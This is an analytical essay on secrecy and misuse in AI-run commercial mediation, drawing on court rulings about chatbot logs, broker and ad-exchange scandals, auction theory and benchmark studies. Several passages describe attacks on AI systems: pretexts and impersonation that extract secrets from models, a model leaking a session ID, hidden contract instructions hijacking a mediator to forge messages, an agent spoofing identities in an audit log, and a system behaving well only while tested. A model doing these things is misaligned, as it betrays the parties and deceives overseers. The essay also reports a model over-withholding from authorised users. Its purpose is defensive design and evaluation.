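Members of the Fed committee all wanted a sound economy and feared looking foolish. Aster has a much stronger reason to hold back than they did, because it fears losing most of a million in a single negotiation. Preparing more won't make it safe for Aster to reveal its 4 million limit to Birch.

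The Fed evidence is more relevant to decision-makers, such as a human arbitrator reviewing an AI's draft award, than to people sharing confidences. If the losing party could read the draft and see how long the arbitrator had it open, the arbitrator would have good reason to study the case properly. But the arbitrator might also hesitate to change the draft, because the loser could attack every change. If the Fed evidence carries over to arbitration, arbitrators still building a reputation would feel both pressures most.

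The Fed's members changed how they spoke even though nobody outside would read their words for five years, so sealing a mediation log for a year or two might not restore candour if the parties know that it will open. A custodian's record is different because it opens only after a complaint. Neither the Fed studies nor the laboratory games address how people behave when there is, say, a one in 200 chance that a reviewer will read their words.

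Parties to a dispute can go off the record more easily than the committee could. If Aster is nervous about the log, its chief executive can phone Birch's. The log then omits the most important conversation, and neither company can later prove what the other said.

In a 2018 survey of arbitration users by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case, 87% called confidentiality important in international commercial arbitration. But the opponent in an arbitration already sees all the evidence, so the answers mainly concern keeping competitors and the press out. They don't show what a party would hold back from a mediator whose log the other side could read.

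People may be more open with a machine than with a person if they think no person is listening. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues, people answered personal questions from a virtual interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of disclosing things than those who believed a human did. Dyspute.ai's overseers can read the intake chats, so its users might lose some of that openness. However, the experiment's participants had no opponent who could profit from their answers.

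None of these experiments varied who could read a mediator's log, but a new experiment easily could. Researchers could assign each participant a limit, as in most bargaining experiments, and have them report it to an AI mediator. They would tell some pairs that the other side would read the log, some that a reviewer would read it only after a complaint, and some that nobody would. The gap between the assigned limits and the reported ones would measure candour directly. The pairs should play many rounds, since honesty in the Hong Kong experiment took time to decline.

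### Whether anyone can promise secrecy

Even a party that trusts the operator has to consider that a court may let others read the record. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a former chief executive facing fraud charges used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to work through possible defences, then shared the results with his lawyers. Federal agents found the documents on devices they had seized, and Judge Jed Rakoff, in New York, ruled that the prosecutors could read them.

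Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, so talking to it is not talking to counsel. He also found that Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to use his conversations for training and disclose them to the authorities. The separate protection for materials that lawyers prepare for a case did not apply, he found, because Heppner had acted on his own initiative. Rakoff left open whether the result would have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude.

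In the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled more favorably for the chatbot user in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff was representing herself, and the judge refused to make her hand over her work with ChatGPT. The judge reasoned that the work was her own preparation for the case and that typing it into a chatbot did not disclose it to her opponent.

Chat logs can also become evidence in lawsuits to which the people who wrote them are not parties. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to erase. That duty ended in September. In November she ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and district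 judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Stein reasoned that the users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had secretly recorded, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

American courts have no special rule that shields AI logs. A litigant can generally obtain them if they are relevant and the request is proportionate, unless the other side shows that a privilege applies. Mediation privilege may be stronger than anything Heppner could claim, but a mediation run entirely by software may fall outside it. An operator can therefore promise Aster that it won't volunteer the log to Birch, but not that no judge will order it to produce the log, and it should not claim otherwise in its terms of service.

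Removing names, as OpenAI had to do, would not help Aster much. Anyone in the industry who saw the seller's 4 million limit, the buyer's 6 million limit, the product and the month could probably guess who the parties were.

### How much each position depends on candour

Despite this evidence, there is still a case for letting both sides read everything when an AI arbitrator decides, since the parties already see each other's submissions and a draft that both sides can read might make the human reviewer more careful. That case looks weak for a price negotiation. By the end of the Hong Kong experiment, only 12% of people with something to hide admitted it when the other side could see their message.

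The evidence on candour best supports keeping each side's disclosures from the other, but that support is weaker than defenders of the practice tend to assume. Casella and colleagues found more honesty but no more settlements, and some of that honesty probably came from the mediator's rule rather than from confidentiality. An operator that wants candour should therefore publish a rule that makes lying unprofitable and explain it in plain words. It should also delete the records of the private channels early, because a court can order it to keep any that still exist.

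A custodian makes the legal problem worse in one respect, because it keeps records that the operator would have destroyed. Splitting the key protects those records from a thief, but a judge can order two of the holders to combine their shares. The contract should at least require the custodian to tell both companies about any legal demand for the records, so that Aster can object before anyone opens them.

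Published proofs shouldn't make anyone less candid, since a commitment reveals nothing by itself. But Aster keeps its messages and random numbers so that it can later prove what it said, and it stores them on its own computers, much as Heppner kept his documents on his. A court could order Aster to produce them to learn its limit, and the commitment would then prove that the limit was genuine.

Sealed hardware is the only arrangement in which the operator might truthfully tell a judge that it has nothing readable to hand over. A judge could still order the operator to start running a different program that keeps a copy. That program would have a different hash, so Aster's software would not send the limit unless Aster agreed to the change. The protection does not cover whatever Aster has saved for itself.

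## Whether mediators misuse what only they can see

If Aster tells the mediator its real limit, the operator might profit from the figure, or the model might accidentally reveal it to Birch. AI mediators are too new to have much of a track record, but stockbrokers and advertising exchanges have handled rivals' secrets for years, and regulators have caught some of them misusing that information.

### A broker that traded against its clients

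A pension fund that wants to buy a million shares tries to hide its plan, because the price will rise once other traders know. Such investors often use a dark pool, a private trading venue that matches buyers with sellers without displaying their orders. The American broker ITG ran one called POSIT. ITG promised to keep orders and clients' identities confidential, and it marketed itself as an "agency-only" broker, meaning one that does not trade for its own profit.

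From April 2010 to July 2011 it secretly did. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2015), described the scheme in an order whose facts ITG admitted. An in-house trading desk called Project Omega tapped a software tool that ITG's sales and support teams used. This gave the desk a live feed of the orders that other brokers had sent to ITG, including the client, the stock, the number of shares and whether the client was buying or selling. The SEC gives an example of how the desk made money:

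1. The feed shows that a client wants to buy a stock. The highest price anyone is bidding for it is $10.00, and the lowest anyone is asking is $10.02.
2. Omega buys the stock for $10.00 on a public market.
3. ITG's software sends the client's order to POSIT.
4. Omega sells the client the stock there for $10.02 and keeps two cents a share.

The scheme earned the full two cents only if the client's order was set to accept the asking price, so one of Omega's programmers checked with the staff who ran POSIT that it was set this way.

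ITG's compliance department had forbidden this in memos of April and June 2010, which barred the desk from seeing clients' orders. But the executive who ran Omega also managed POSIT and ITG's trading software, and he misled the department about how the desk worked. Senior managers found out in December 2010. The chief executive had asked two colleagues to gather information about the desk for a board presentation, and the Omega executive admitted that the desk was trading on the feed.

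The chief executive reprimanded him, but he kept both jobs. The desk was trading again by about 21 December, without the live feeds. Omega could still see which clients were using POSIT until July, when ITG dismissed him and closed the desk. ITG told neither its clients nor the SEC during that time.

Omega brought in about $2.1 million, a small sum for a group that reported revenue of around $560 million in 2014. ITG paid $20.3 million to settle the case, including an $18 million penalty that the SEC (2015) called its largest to date against a venue of this kind. ITG worried about its reputation, but it responded by keeping the desk secret rather than avoiding the risk.

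The SEC (2018) later found that ITG had also passed clients' trading information to outsiders. ITG neither admitted nor denied the finding. From 2010 to mid-2015, ITG sent about ten high-frequency trading firms two lists every morning. One showed the 100 stocks with the most orders of a certain type in POSIT the day before, and the other showed the 100 with the most completed trades involving such orders. The lists named no clients, but an ITG salesman advised the firms to look for stocks that ranked high on the first list and low on the second, because somebody probably still wanted to trade them.

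During those years, several clients asked ITG in writing whether it gave their order information to third parties, and ITG said no. So Aster would gain little by asking its mediator's operator the same question. It should also be wary of an operator that promises to share only statistics. A weekly list of industries where price talks had just failed would name nobody, but a rival supplier could use it to find Birch.

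### An exchange that saw its rivals' bids

Google's customers knew more about what it was doing, but that did not protect them. Website publishers manage their advertising space with Google's software and auction it on Google's exchange, AdX. Many advertisers bid through Google's buying tools. Google therefore works for both buyers and sellers while running the auction between them.

In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of this business. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), she found that Google had created dozens of policies to disadvantage competitors and manipulate auctions in its own favour. One of them, Last Look, let Google's exchange see the best price from rival exchanges before bidding. If that price was $2, Google's exchange could win the ad space for $2.01,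 even for an advertiser that would otherwise have bid $3.

People in the industry knew about Last Look, and Google ended it in 2019. But the Justice Department and 17 states, which brought the case, presented evidence that Google repeatedly found new ways to favour itself after dropping policies that clients considered unfair. Publishers could complain, but they had few good alternatives. Aster and Birch can take their business elsewhere as long as several operators offer AI mediation.

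In September 2026, Brinkema refused to make Google sell AdX. She called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", as TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports. Google must instead follow rules of conduct for six years under a court-appointed monitor. It must share real-time auction data with rival exchanges, and it may not steer bids from its main buying tool to its own exchange unless that serves the advertiser's instructions. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she also declined to make Google publish the code that decides its auctions.

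The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief", but *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission has said only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct. ITG's experience supports the Commission's view. Its written rules failed because one executive ran both the dark pool and the desk that profited from it. An outside monitor might do better than ITG's compliance department, which relied on what that executive told it. Aster and Birch would be safer still choosing an operator with no other business that could use their limits.

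These cases show that misuse happens and can be profitable, but not how common it is, because enforcement orders leave out both honest brokers and dishonest ones who weren't caught.

### Sellers who could overcharge unseen

Laboratory experiments can measure how often people cheat when they have the chance. In *Credibility in second-price auctions*, Dianat and Freer (2025) studied auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If two buyers bid 80 and 50 tokens, the higher bidder should get the item for 50.

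Forty-eight people played sellers and 96 played buyers, with two buyers and a seller in each auction. They played ten rounds in groups that changed every round, so no seller could earn a reputation. Everyone knew the rule, but the seller saw both bids and could charge any price up to the winner's own. The winner saw only that price, so a buyer charged 75 couldn't tell whether the seller was overcharging or the other buyer had really bid 75.

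Sellers overcharged in about 82% of the auctions where the two bids differed. Of the 48 sellers, 23 did it every time and only three never did. But on average they took 60% of the gap between the bids, which would make the price 68 in the example, and only six consistently took all of it. They were more likely to overcharge when the gap was larger.

The stated rule seems to have held them back a little. Dianat and Freer gave another 24 sellers the same powers without telling anyone that the price was supposed to equal the lower bid. These sellers charged more than the lower bid 14 percentage points more often and took 27 percentage points more of the gap.

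The buyers expected to be cheated, so they bid only about 83% of what the item was worth to them, compared with 101% when a computer enforced the rule. Cheating still raised sellers' average earnings from 36 tokens per auction to 53. If Aster suspects its mediator, it too has reason to exaggerate its limit, even if Birch can never read the log.

Those sellers kept the extra money, and nobody could trace it to them. A mediation company has a reputation to protect, and if it charges a flat fee, it earns nothing directly from a higher price. An operator that took a percentage of the price would have much the same incentive as the sellers, so Aster and Birch should insist on a flat fee. But a reputation doesn't always prevent abuse. Dianat and Freer quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably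 lower.

### Models that let secrets slip

An honest operator could still run a model that leaks. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a set of tasks in which one AI assistant serves several people with conflicting aims. In one task, the model guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Another AI system plays people who are not on the list and who try to get the information in up to ten rounds of conversation. In some versions they claim to have permission, invent an emergency or pretend to be somebody else.

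The privacy score is the percentage of unauthorised people who got nothing confidential. The usefulness score is the percentage of authorised people who got what they were entitled to. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
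| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.2 kept every secret, but it withheld information from many people who had a right to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared too freely, revealing information it should have kept secret. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, came closest to keeping secrets while still informing the people who had a right to know.

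Privacy scores generally fell as the conversations continued. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 in the tenth. In a closer analysis of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.6 in its first response to 77.8 in its last, and by then it had leaked something in 36% of the scenarios. Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 99.9 to 99.0, and GPT-5.2 stayed at 100. An operator that tests its mediator with a single question could therefore miss leaks that would appear during a week of negotiation.

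Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, refused an unauthorised request. After the person invented a pretext, it revealed a confidential session ID while still insisting that direct access was prohibited. A mediator could fail in the same way by refusing to tell Birch the seller's limit and then using the 4 million figure when explaining its proposal.

The test differs from mediation in ways that matter for choosing a model. It mainly looks for exact secrets, such as passwords, so a hint that the seller "has more room than it admits" would probably not count as a leak. Low usefulness scores are also less worrying in a mediator, because Aster already knows its own limit and doesn't need the model to reveal it. A strict model like GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore suit the job better than its score of 60.4 suggests, provided it can still use the limits to find a price.

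### Why models struggle with two masters

Yang and colleagues blame the way companies train these models. Training conversations usually have a single "user", and a second training stage rewards the model with a single score for how good people find its answers. A model trained this way has no built-in way to keep Aster's interests and permissions separate from Birch's. Operators typically put both companies' messages into one block of text, with each message labeled with its sender's name.

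Follow-up tests by Yang and colleagues only partly support this explanation. In a meeting-scheduling task, four models succeeded 15 to 32 percentage points more often when one organiser spoke for all the participants, so serving several people at once did seem to make the task harder. But when the researchers reran the secrecy test with the attacker alone in the conversation, three of the four models leaked more, and GPT-5.2's privacy score fell from 100 to 68. Yang and colleagues suggest that the authorised users had helped keep the model to its rules.

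That result is a warning for mediators, because Birch talks to the model alone in a private channel. An operator should test the private channels separately, with long conversations and persistent attackers.

Aster can't retrain the operator's model or add its own safeguards. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, makes a similar point about AI agents that work across company boundaries. When several organisations share a system, none of them can control all of it, and they need to agree on rules. For Aster and Birch, those rules should cover how the operator keeps their secrets apart.

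Yang and colleagues recommend access checks outside the model, since the model may not follow its instructions. A mediator could go further and run two copies of the model, one for each company. Each copy would pass its company's limit to a short piece of ordinary code, which would calculate a price and send it back to both. The copy talking to Birch couldn't reveal Aster's limit, whatever Birch asked, because it would never have received it. This works less well when the mediator has to trade price against deadlines or payment terms. In that case, a third copy could read both sides' information, as long as it could send out only proposed terms and never wrote to either company directly.

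### Whether the mediator takes sides

A mediator can keep every secret and still favour one party. One Muses-Bench test touches on this by checking whether models defer to impressive job titles. The models had to follow the person with the highest stated authority, who in one version was usually an intern or a junior employee. The models were told that authority depended on who owned the task, not on seniority. In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, while the other three models' accuracy stayed about the same. A mediator with the same weakness might give a landlord's legal director more credit than a tenant, even if the operator had told it to ignore job titles.

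Research on AI systems that grade written answers suggests other possible biases. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between pairs of similar answers, then asked again with the order swapped. It gave the same verdict both times for only about two thirds of the pairs. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that language models tended to rate their own summaries above those of other models and people. If Birch wrote its submissions with the model the mediator runs on, it might gain an advantage that neither company intended.

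Those models are now old, and judging a summary is much easier than judging a dispute. An operator could test its own mediator by rerunning finished cases with one detail changed. It could replace a new customer's name with a regular client's, or rewrite one side's argument in clumsier prose without changing the facts. If Aster's price rose from 5 million to 5.4 million when Aster was given a regular client's name, the mediator would be favouring regular clients. The operator would have to run each version several times, because a model can give different answers to the same case.

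### What would have stopped ITG

If POSIT had shown every client the whole record, the clients could have caught Omega quickly, as long as the record listed who received the live feed. But they would also have seen one another's orders, which they used a dark pool to hide. Opening only the access list would have exposed Omega without revealing those orders.

The evidence is strongest against the second position, in which only the operator sees everything. ITG's clients had that arrangement, and neither a promise of confidentiality nor a compliance department protected them. The arrangement may still be good enough for a dispute over a deposit, where the secrets have little value to anyone else. For a deal worth millions, the companies should at least require the operator to keep its sales staff from seeing the record.

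A custodian that waited for complaints would have missed Omega, because the clients suspected nothing. The access rule should therefore include random inspections. If a reviewer examined one mediation in 50, an operator that misused every record would have about a 98% chance of being inspected at least once in 200 cases. The reviewer could also rerun some of the inspected cases to look for favouritism.

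Published proofs would have stopped most of the cheating in Dianat and Freer's auctions, because a seller who had to prove that the price matched the other buyer's committed bid could not have invented a higher price. But they would not have stopped Omega, because the desk copied clients' orders without altering them.

Sealed hardware could have cut off Omega's feed altogether, if the seal held and outsiders had checked that the program sent orders nowhere else. A sealed model could still leak information in its messages to Birch, so giving each company its own copy of the model would help prevent that too.

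## What misuse each side can detect from its part of the record

ITG's clients could read everything the broker sent them and still didn't know that one of its desks was watching their orders. Aster could be in the same position if it reads only its own part of the mediator's record, which would make some kinds of cheating obvious but contain no trace of others.

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) worked out which auctions give the operator nothing to gain from cheating that no single bidder could detect. They call these auctions credible. They assume that the operator talks to each bidder privately and will break its own rules whenever it can gain by doing so undetected. Their "auctioneer" can be any mediator that runs a set of rules.

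In a second-price auction like those in Dianat and Freer's experiment, two bidders might offer 100 and 60, so the winner should pay 60. If the operator claims that the other bid was 99 and charges 99, it gains 39. The winner knows only its own bid, and a rival could have bid 99. The loser bid 60 and lost, as it should have. Each bidder's experience has what Akbarpour and Li call an innocent explanation, so neither has grounds to complain. Most of the sellers in the experiment overcharged in this way. By contrast, the citations in the Quebec award had no innocent explanation, because the losing side could look them up.

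Akbarpour and Li also describe a middleman who carries a seller's price to a buyer for a 10% commission. The middleman can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference. If Aster asked for 5 million, a dishonest operator could tell Birch the price was 5.5 million and keep the extra half a million. The companies can prevent this fairly easily by signing the same contract and paying each other directly.

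### Why an auction cannot have everything

Ideally, an auction would need only one sealed bid from each bidder, make honest bidding the best strategy, and give the operator no reason to cheat. Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction can have any two of these properties but not all three. The proof covers auctions that earn the seller as much as possible and charge only the winner, and it assumes bidders' valuations are independent and follow the same fairly regular distribution.

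| Auction | One sealed bid each | Honest bidding is best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price: the winner pays the next bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price: the winner pays its own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending: the price rises until one bidder is left | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner would notice any price other than its own bid. But a bidder who values the item at 100 has to understate that value to make a profit. In an ascending auction, the price would stop at 60, when the second bidder dropped out. The operator could invent a rival to push the price higher, but it doesn't know that the remaining bidder would go to 100, and it would lose the sale if that bidder quit.

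A mediator could borrow this idea by privately asking Aster and Birch whether each would accept 5 million, instead of asking for their limits. If both said yes, they would have a deal, and the operator would have learned only that Aster's limit was no higher than 5 million and Birch's no lower. But with only one price to consider, the companies would miss a possible deal if that price fell outside the range between their limits. If the mediator tried other prices after a refusal, each company would be tempted to refuse and wait for a better one.

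Even the first-price auction stops being credible if the operator has a secret. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) gives an example with two buyers who each value an item at 1 or 2. The seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7, and the buyers don't know which. A low-cost seller should set a minimum price of 1, and a high-cost seller a minimum of 2.

Suppose a low-cost seller tells the first buyer that the minimum is 1, receives a bid of 1.67, and then tells the second buyer that the minimum is 2. Half the time the second buyer pays 2, and otherwise the seller accepts the first buyer's 1.67, so it averages about 1.83. Neither buyer can object, because an honest seller might have set either minimum. Announcing one minimum publicly would stop this. For the same reason, a mediator's operator should publish one set of instructions for both companies.

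### Bids that the operator can't invent afterwards

Commitments can get around the three-way trade-off, but they require a second round. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) proposes an auction in which each bidder first sends a commitment to its bid, and the operator forwards all the commitments to everyone. The bidders then reveal their bids, and the operator forwards those too. If the bids were 100 and 60, the winner can check that the other bid was 60. To charge 99, the operator would have had to commit to a fake bid of 99 before it knew that anybody had bid 100.

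The operator could still plant fake bids and reveal only the useful ones. Suppose there is one real buyer, who values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the minimum price is 1. An honest seller earns 1. A dishonest seller commits to a fake bid of 2 and waits for the buyer's bid. If the buyer bids 2, the seller reveals the fake and charges 2. If the buyer bids 1, the seller claims the other bidder has disappeared and charges 1. The dishonest seller earns 1.5 on average.

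Ferreira and Weinberg propose fining every bidder who commits to a bid but doesn't reveal it, and paying the fine to the winner. With a fine of 1, the dishonest seller still earns 2 from the keen buyer. But when the buyer bids 1, the seller either reveals the fake bid and sells nothing, or conceals it and pays out everything it receives. Its average earnings fall back to 1, so it gains nothing by cheating. Fines work if very high valuations are rare enough, but Ferreira and Weinberg also construct a case where huge valuations are common enough that no fine would deter the seller.

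Lovén et al. (2026), in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, restore credibility in a different kind of market partly by having each participant send its signed messages directly to all the others rather than through the operator. The operator publishes a fixed list of participants in advance.

Aster and Birch already know who they are dealing with, so a mediator can't invent a third company. They could exchange commitments to their limits directly before the mediator proposed anything. But the auction's second round would require them to reveal those limits to each other, which is what they hired a mediator to avoid. They would need a proof that doesn't open the commitments, like the one for the midpoint rule.

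### A price of 5.5 million

The two limits are 4 million and 6 million. Suppose the published rule is to propose the midpoint, 5 million, but the mediator proposes 5.5 million. Aster then gets 1.5 million of the 2 million gain, or three quarters.

Birch has lost half a million but can't tell, because it knows only its own limit of 6 million, and 5.5 million would be the correct midpoint if Aster's limit were 5 million. Aster would likewise conclude that Birch's limit was 7 million. Somebody has to see both limits to know that the price is wrong.

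*A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2023) measures how many participants must pool what they know to expose a departure from the rules. In a first-price auction, two are always enough. If the item went to a bidder who offered 60 when somebody else had offered 100, those two could discover it by comparing bids. In a second-price auction, it may take all of them. If the winner was charged 99, nine of ten bidders could find that the second-highest bid among them was 60, but the tenth might have bid 99.

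Pooling everything is hard even with only two companies. To find out whether 5.5 million was fair, Birch would have to tell Aster that it could pay 6 million, and Aster would have no reason to help once it suspected that the error was in its favour. The same problem affects other kinds of misuse.

| Misuse | What the victim can find alone | What both companies can find together |
|---|---|---|
| The mediator leaks Aster's limit | A suspiciously good offer from Birch, but no proof | The leaking message, if Birch kept it and hands it over |
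| The mediator favours Aster | Nothing from a single price | A departure from a published formula, if both reveal their limits |
| The operator alters the record | Changes to the victim's own messages, if it kept receipts | Different versions of the instructions |
| Birch hides instructions in a contract | Nothing, unless Aster receives the same file | The hidden text, though Birch has no reason to help |
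| The operator sells Birch's limit to another supplier | Perhaps a suspicious offer from that supplier | No more than Birch could find alone |

Aster and Birch can therefore protect their own messages quite well, but they depend on someone else to detect most leaks and nearly all favouritism.

### Ninety-nine cases

Even someone who sees both limits can't learn much from one price unless the mediator follows a fixed formula. A mediator that also weighs deadlines and payment terms will often have good reasons to depart from an even split. Suppose a fair mediator gives sellers 50% of the gain on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the shares follow a bell curve, it would give the seller 75% or more in about one case in ten.

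Suppose the mediator favours certain sellers by 5 points, so that they get 55% on average. An auditor has to choose how many of their cases to examine. The average of *n* cases varies less than a single case, with a standard deviation of 20/√*n*.

The auditor wants no more than a 5% chance of accusing a fair mediator. In a bell curve, 5% of results are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so the auditor should raise the alarm only if the sellers' average share exceeds

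50 + 1.645 × 20/√*n*.

The auditor also wants an 80% chance of catching the biased mediator. This requires the biased average of 55 to be 0.842 standard deviations above the alarm level, because 80% of results in a bell curve are higher than 0.842 standard deviations below the average. The 5-point bias therefore has to cover both distances:

5 = (1.645 + 0.842) × 20/√*n*.

This gives √*n* ≈ 9.95 and *n* ≈ 98.9, so the auditor needs 99 cases. The alarm level is then an average share of about 53.3%.

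Smaller biases are harder to find, because halving the bias quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. A 10-point bias takes 25 cases to detect, and a 1-point bias takes nearly 2,500. On deals the size of Aster and Birch's, a 5-point bias moves 100,000 per deal. An operator could shift 9.9 million to its favourite clients over those 99 cases and still have a one in five chance of passing the test.

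Aster and Birch negotiate once a year, so they would need 99 years. A company that used the same mediator for 20 sales a year would have enough cases in five years, but it would know only its own limits. The operator has both sides' limits in every case, and a custodian or regulator with access to the full records would have them too. A large company that uses the mediator constantly might also have many cases, but it is more likely to benefit from a bias towards regular clients than to report one.

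Even thousands of cases can't settle whether there was misuse if nobody knows what a fair result would be. In the 2000s, Public Citizen, an American consumer group, spent eight months studying 34,000 credit card arbitrations handled by the National Arbitration Forum. It could do this only because California, unlike any other state, required arbitration companies to disclose their cases. The arbitrators ruled against consumers 94% of the time, according to Common Dreams' *Forced Arbitration Ubiquitous, New Public Citizen Study Finds* (2009).

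That figure alone doesn't show bias. A critic writing in Auto Dealer Today described the disputes as collection cases, and many of the consumers may have owed the money. Showing bias would require comparing the rulings with those a fair arbitrator would make in the same cases. The bias calculation does without this comparison only by assuming that a fair mediator averages 50%.

Made-up cases provide evidence faster, since the tester chooses both sides' limits and knows the fair answer if there is a formula for it. Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, study how many such tests an outsider needs to check whether a system rewards honest bids. Their basic test changes one participant's bid, holds the others fixed, and looks for cases where bidding more gets the bidder less. The number of tests needed is roughly proportional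 to the number of participants divided by the share of outcomes that would have to change for the system to reward honest bids. If 1% of a mediator's outcomes had to change, finding the problem would take about ten times as many tests as if 10% did.

Testing is a poor way to find a rare fault, because finding it could require trying almost every combination of bids. An operator that favoured a single client might therefore pass. It might also recognise the tests and behave well until they ended, although an attestation from sealed hardware could show that the same program handled the real cases.

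### Readers with a reason to look

An open log helps only if somebody reads it. On 14 September 2015, the security company Symantec created an unauthorised certificate for google.com during an internal test. Chrome had required authorities to log that type of certificate since January, and Google found it in the public Certificate Transparency logs within days, as Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) reported in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*.

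Symantec investigated itself and admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Google, an outsider, then searched the logs and found several more that Symantec had missed, with "a few minutes of work", according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, not just one type.

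Ten years later, the system worked much less well. The internet company Cloudflare runs a public service at 1.1.1.1 that devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for that address without permission. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare began to investigate only in September 2025, after outsiders had reported them. One outsider posted an *Incident Report* on a public mailing list, with the certificates' serial numbers and the rules they seemed to break. Two earlier reports had gone directly to Cloudflare, whose staff misjudged both.

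The danger was smaller than the delay suggests. Fina had already revoked nine of the certificates, some within minutes, and said it had issued them for internal testing. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome and products from Apple and Mozilla did not. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

Cloudflare runs some of the logs and sells a service that warns customers about certificates issued in their names, but its own monitoring failed. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists three failures: the company's monitoring system ignored certificates for numerical addresses, it had too many names to review the alerts by hand, and it had not switched on alerts for all of them. The company also calls the discovery lucky, because most software that uses 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates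 to be in a log, and Fina could have left them out.

Cloudflare had a strong motive to check the log, but there were too many entries to go through. Aster would have a motive too, and its own channel might contain only a few dozen messages, which it could check in an hour. The mediator's instructions could be long and change often, so the companies would need software that alerted them to every change. Independent witnesses wouldn't help with this, because they never read the entries.

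In school admissions, a personal stake can matter more than an official role in detecting errors. Grigoryan and Möller describe an error in Boston that kept numerous students from applying to the city's selective schools in 2020. A student's tutor discovered it, rather than the school system's auditors. But in Chicago, officials audited more than 18,200 elementary school admissions, and nearly 6,900 failed. Paid reviewers can therefore find many problems when their job is to check every case, which is a reason to inspect records without waiting for a complaint.

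### When the record itself is wrong

All these readers assume that the entries are true. Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026), in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, tested that assumption on Connexin, a system they had built for teams of AI agents in clinical research, which had passed its own checks. Each agent runs in its own sealed-off container, and all messages pass through a relay that checks whether the sender may contact the recipient and logs the result.

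They then assumed an attacker controlled one agent, called the worker, and tried 12 kinds of attack 100 times each. The relay blocked all 500 attempts to bypass it or send forbidden messages, but six other kinds of attack succeeded in all 600 attempts. The relay accepted whatever sender's name a message contained, so the worker could pose as another agent, the reviewer, and the log attributed the forged messages to the reviewer. The worker could also read messages meant for others without leaving a trace, and it could read the whole log, which was open to every agent.

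A hash tree would have preserved the forged entries unchanged. Alzahrani and Alaskar argue that a false log that investigators trust may be worse than a missing one, because they will confidently blame the wrong agent.

The same flaw could undermine a mediator that ran a separate copy of the model for each company. Suppose Birch uploads a contract whose hidden instructions take over Birch's copy. That copy could send a message under the name of Aster's copy, claiming that Aster would accept 3 million, and the log would attribute the claim to Aster. If every copy could read the log, Birch's copy could also look up Aster's real limit, which the separate copies were meant to keep private.

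Alzahrani and Alaskar repaired the system by giving each agent a secret credential, letting only an agent's own credential open its mailbox, and closing the log to the agents. The repair took about 80 more lines of code and added about a quarter of a millisecond to each message. It blocked all 1,200 attempts and recorded which agent had actually made each refused request to the relay. Because the attacks came from a script, the test shows what a hijacked agent could do but doesn't measure how often one would try. The test also assumed an honest operator, and an operator that hands out the credentials can still forge entries itself. Aster's signed receipts would expose a forgery in Aster's name, since the operator couldn't produce a matching commitment from Aster.

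An accurate log can still leave out important details. ComplexDiscovery describes a company that records who approved an AI system's decision but not how long the approver spent on it. Such a log would prove that a human arbitrator signed an award, but it couldn't show whether the review was a sham. Engineers also sometimes log only one request in 100 to save money. That is often sensible, but it would probably leave out Aster's case. The companies should agree on what the log will contain before the mediation starts, because nobody can add missing details afterwards.

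A model's recorded reasoning may not show what decided its output. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. If the mediator's reasoning gives Birch's tight deadline as the basis for a price of 5.5 million, a reviewer should still rerun the case under another seller's name to see whether the price changes.
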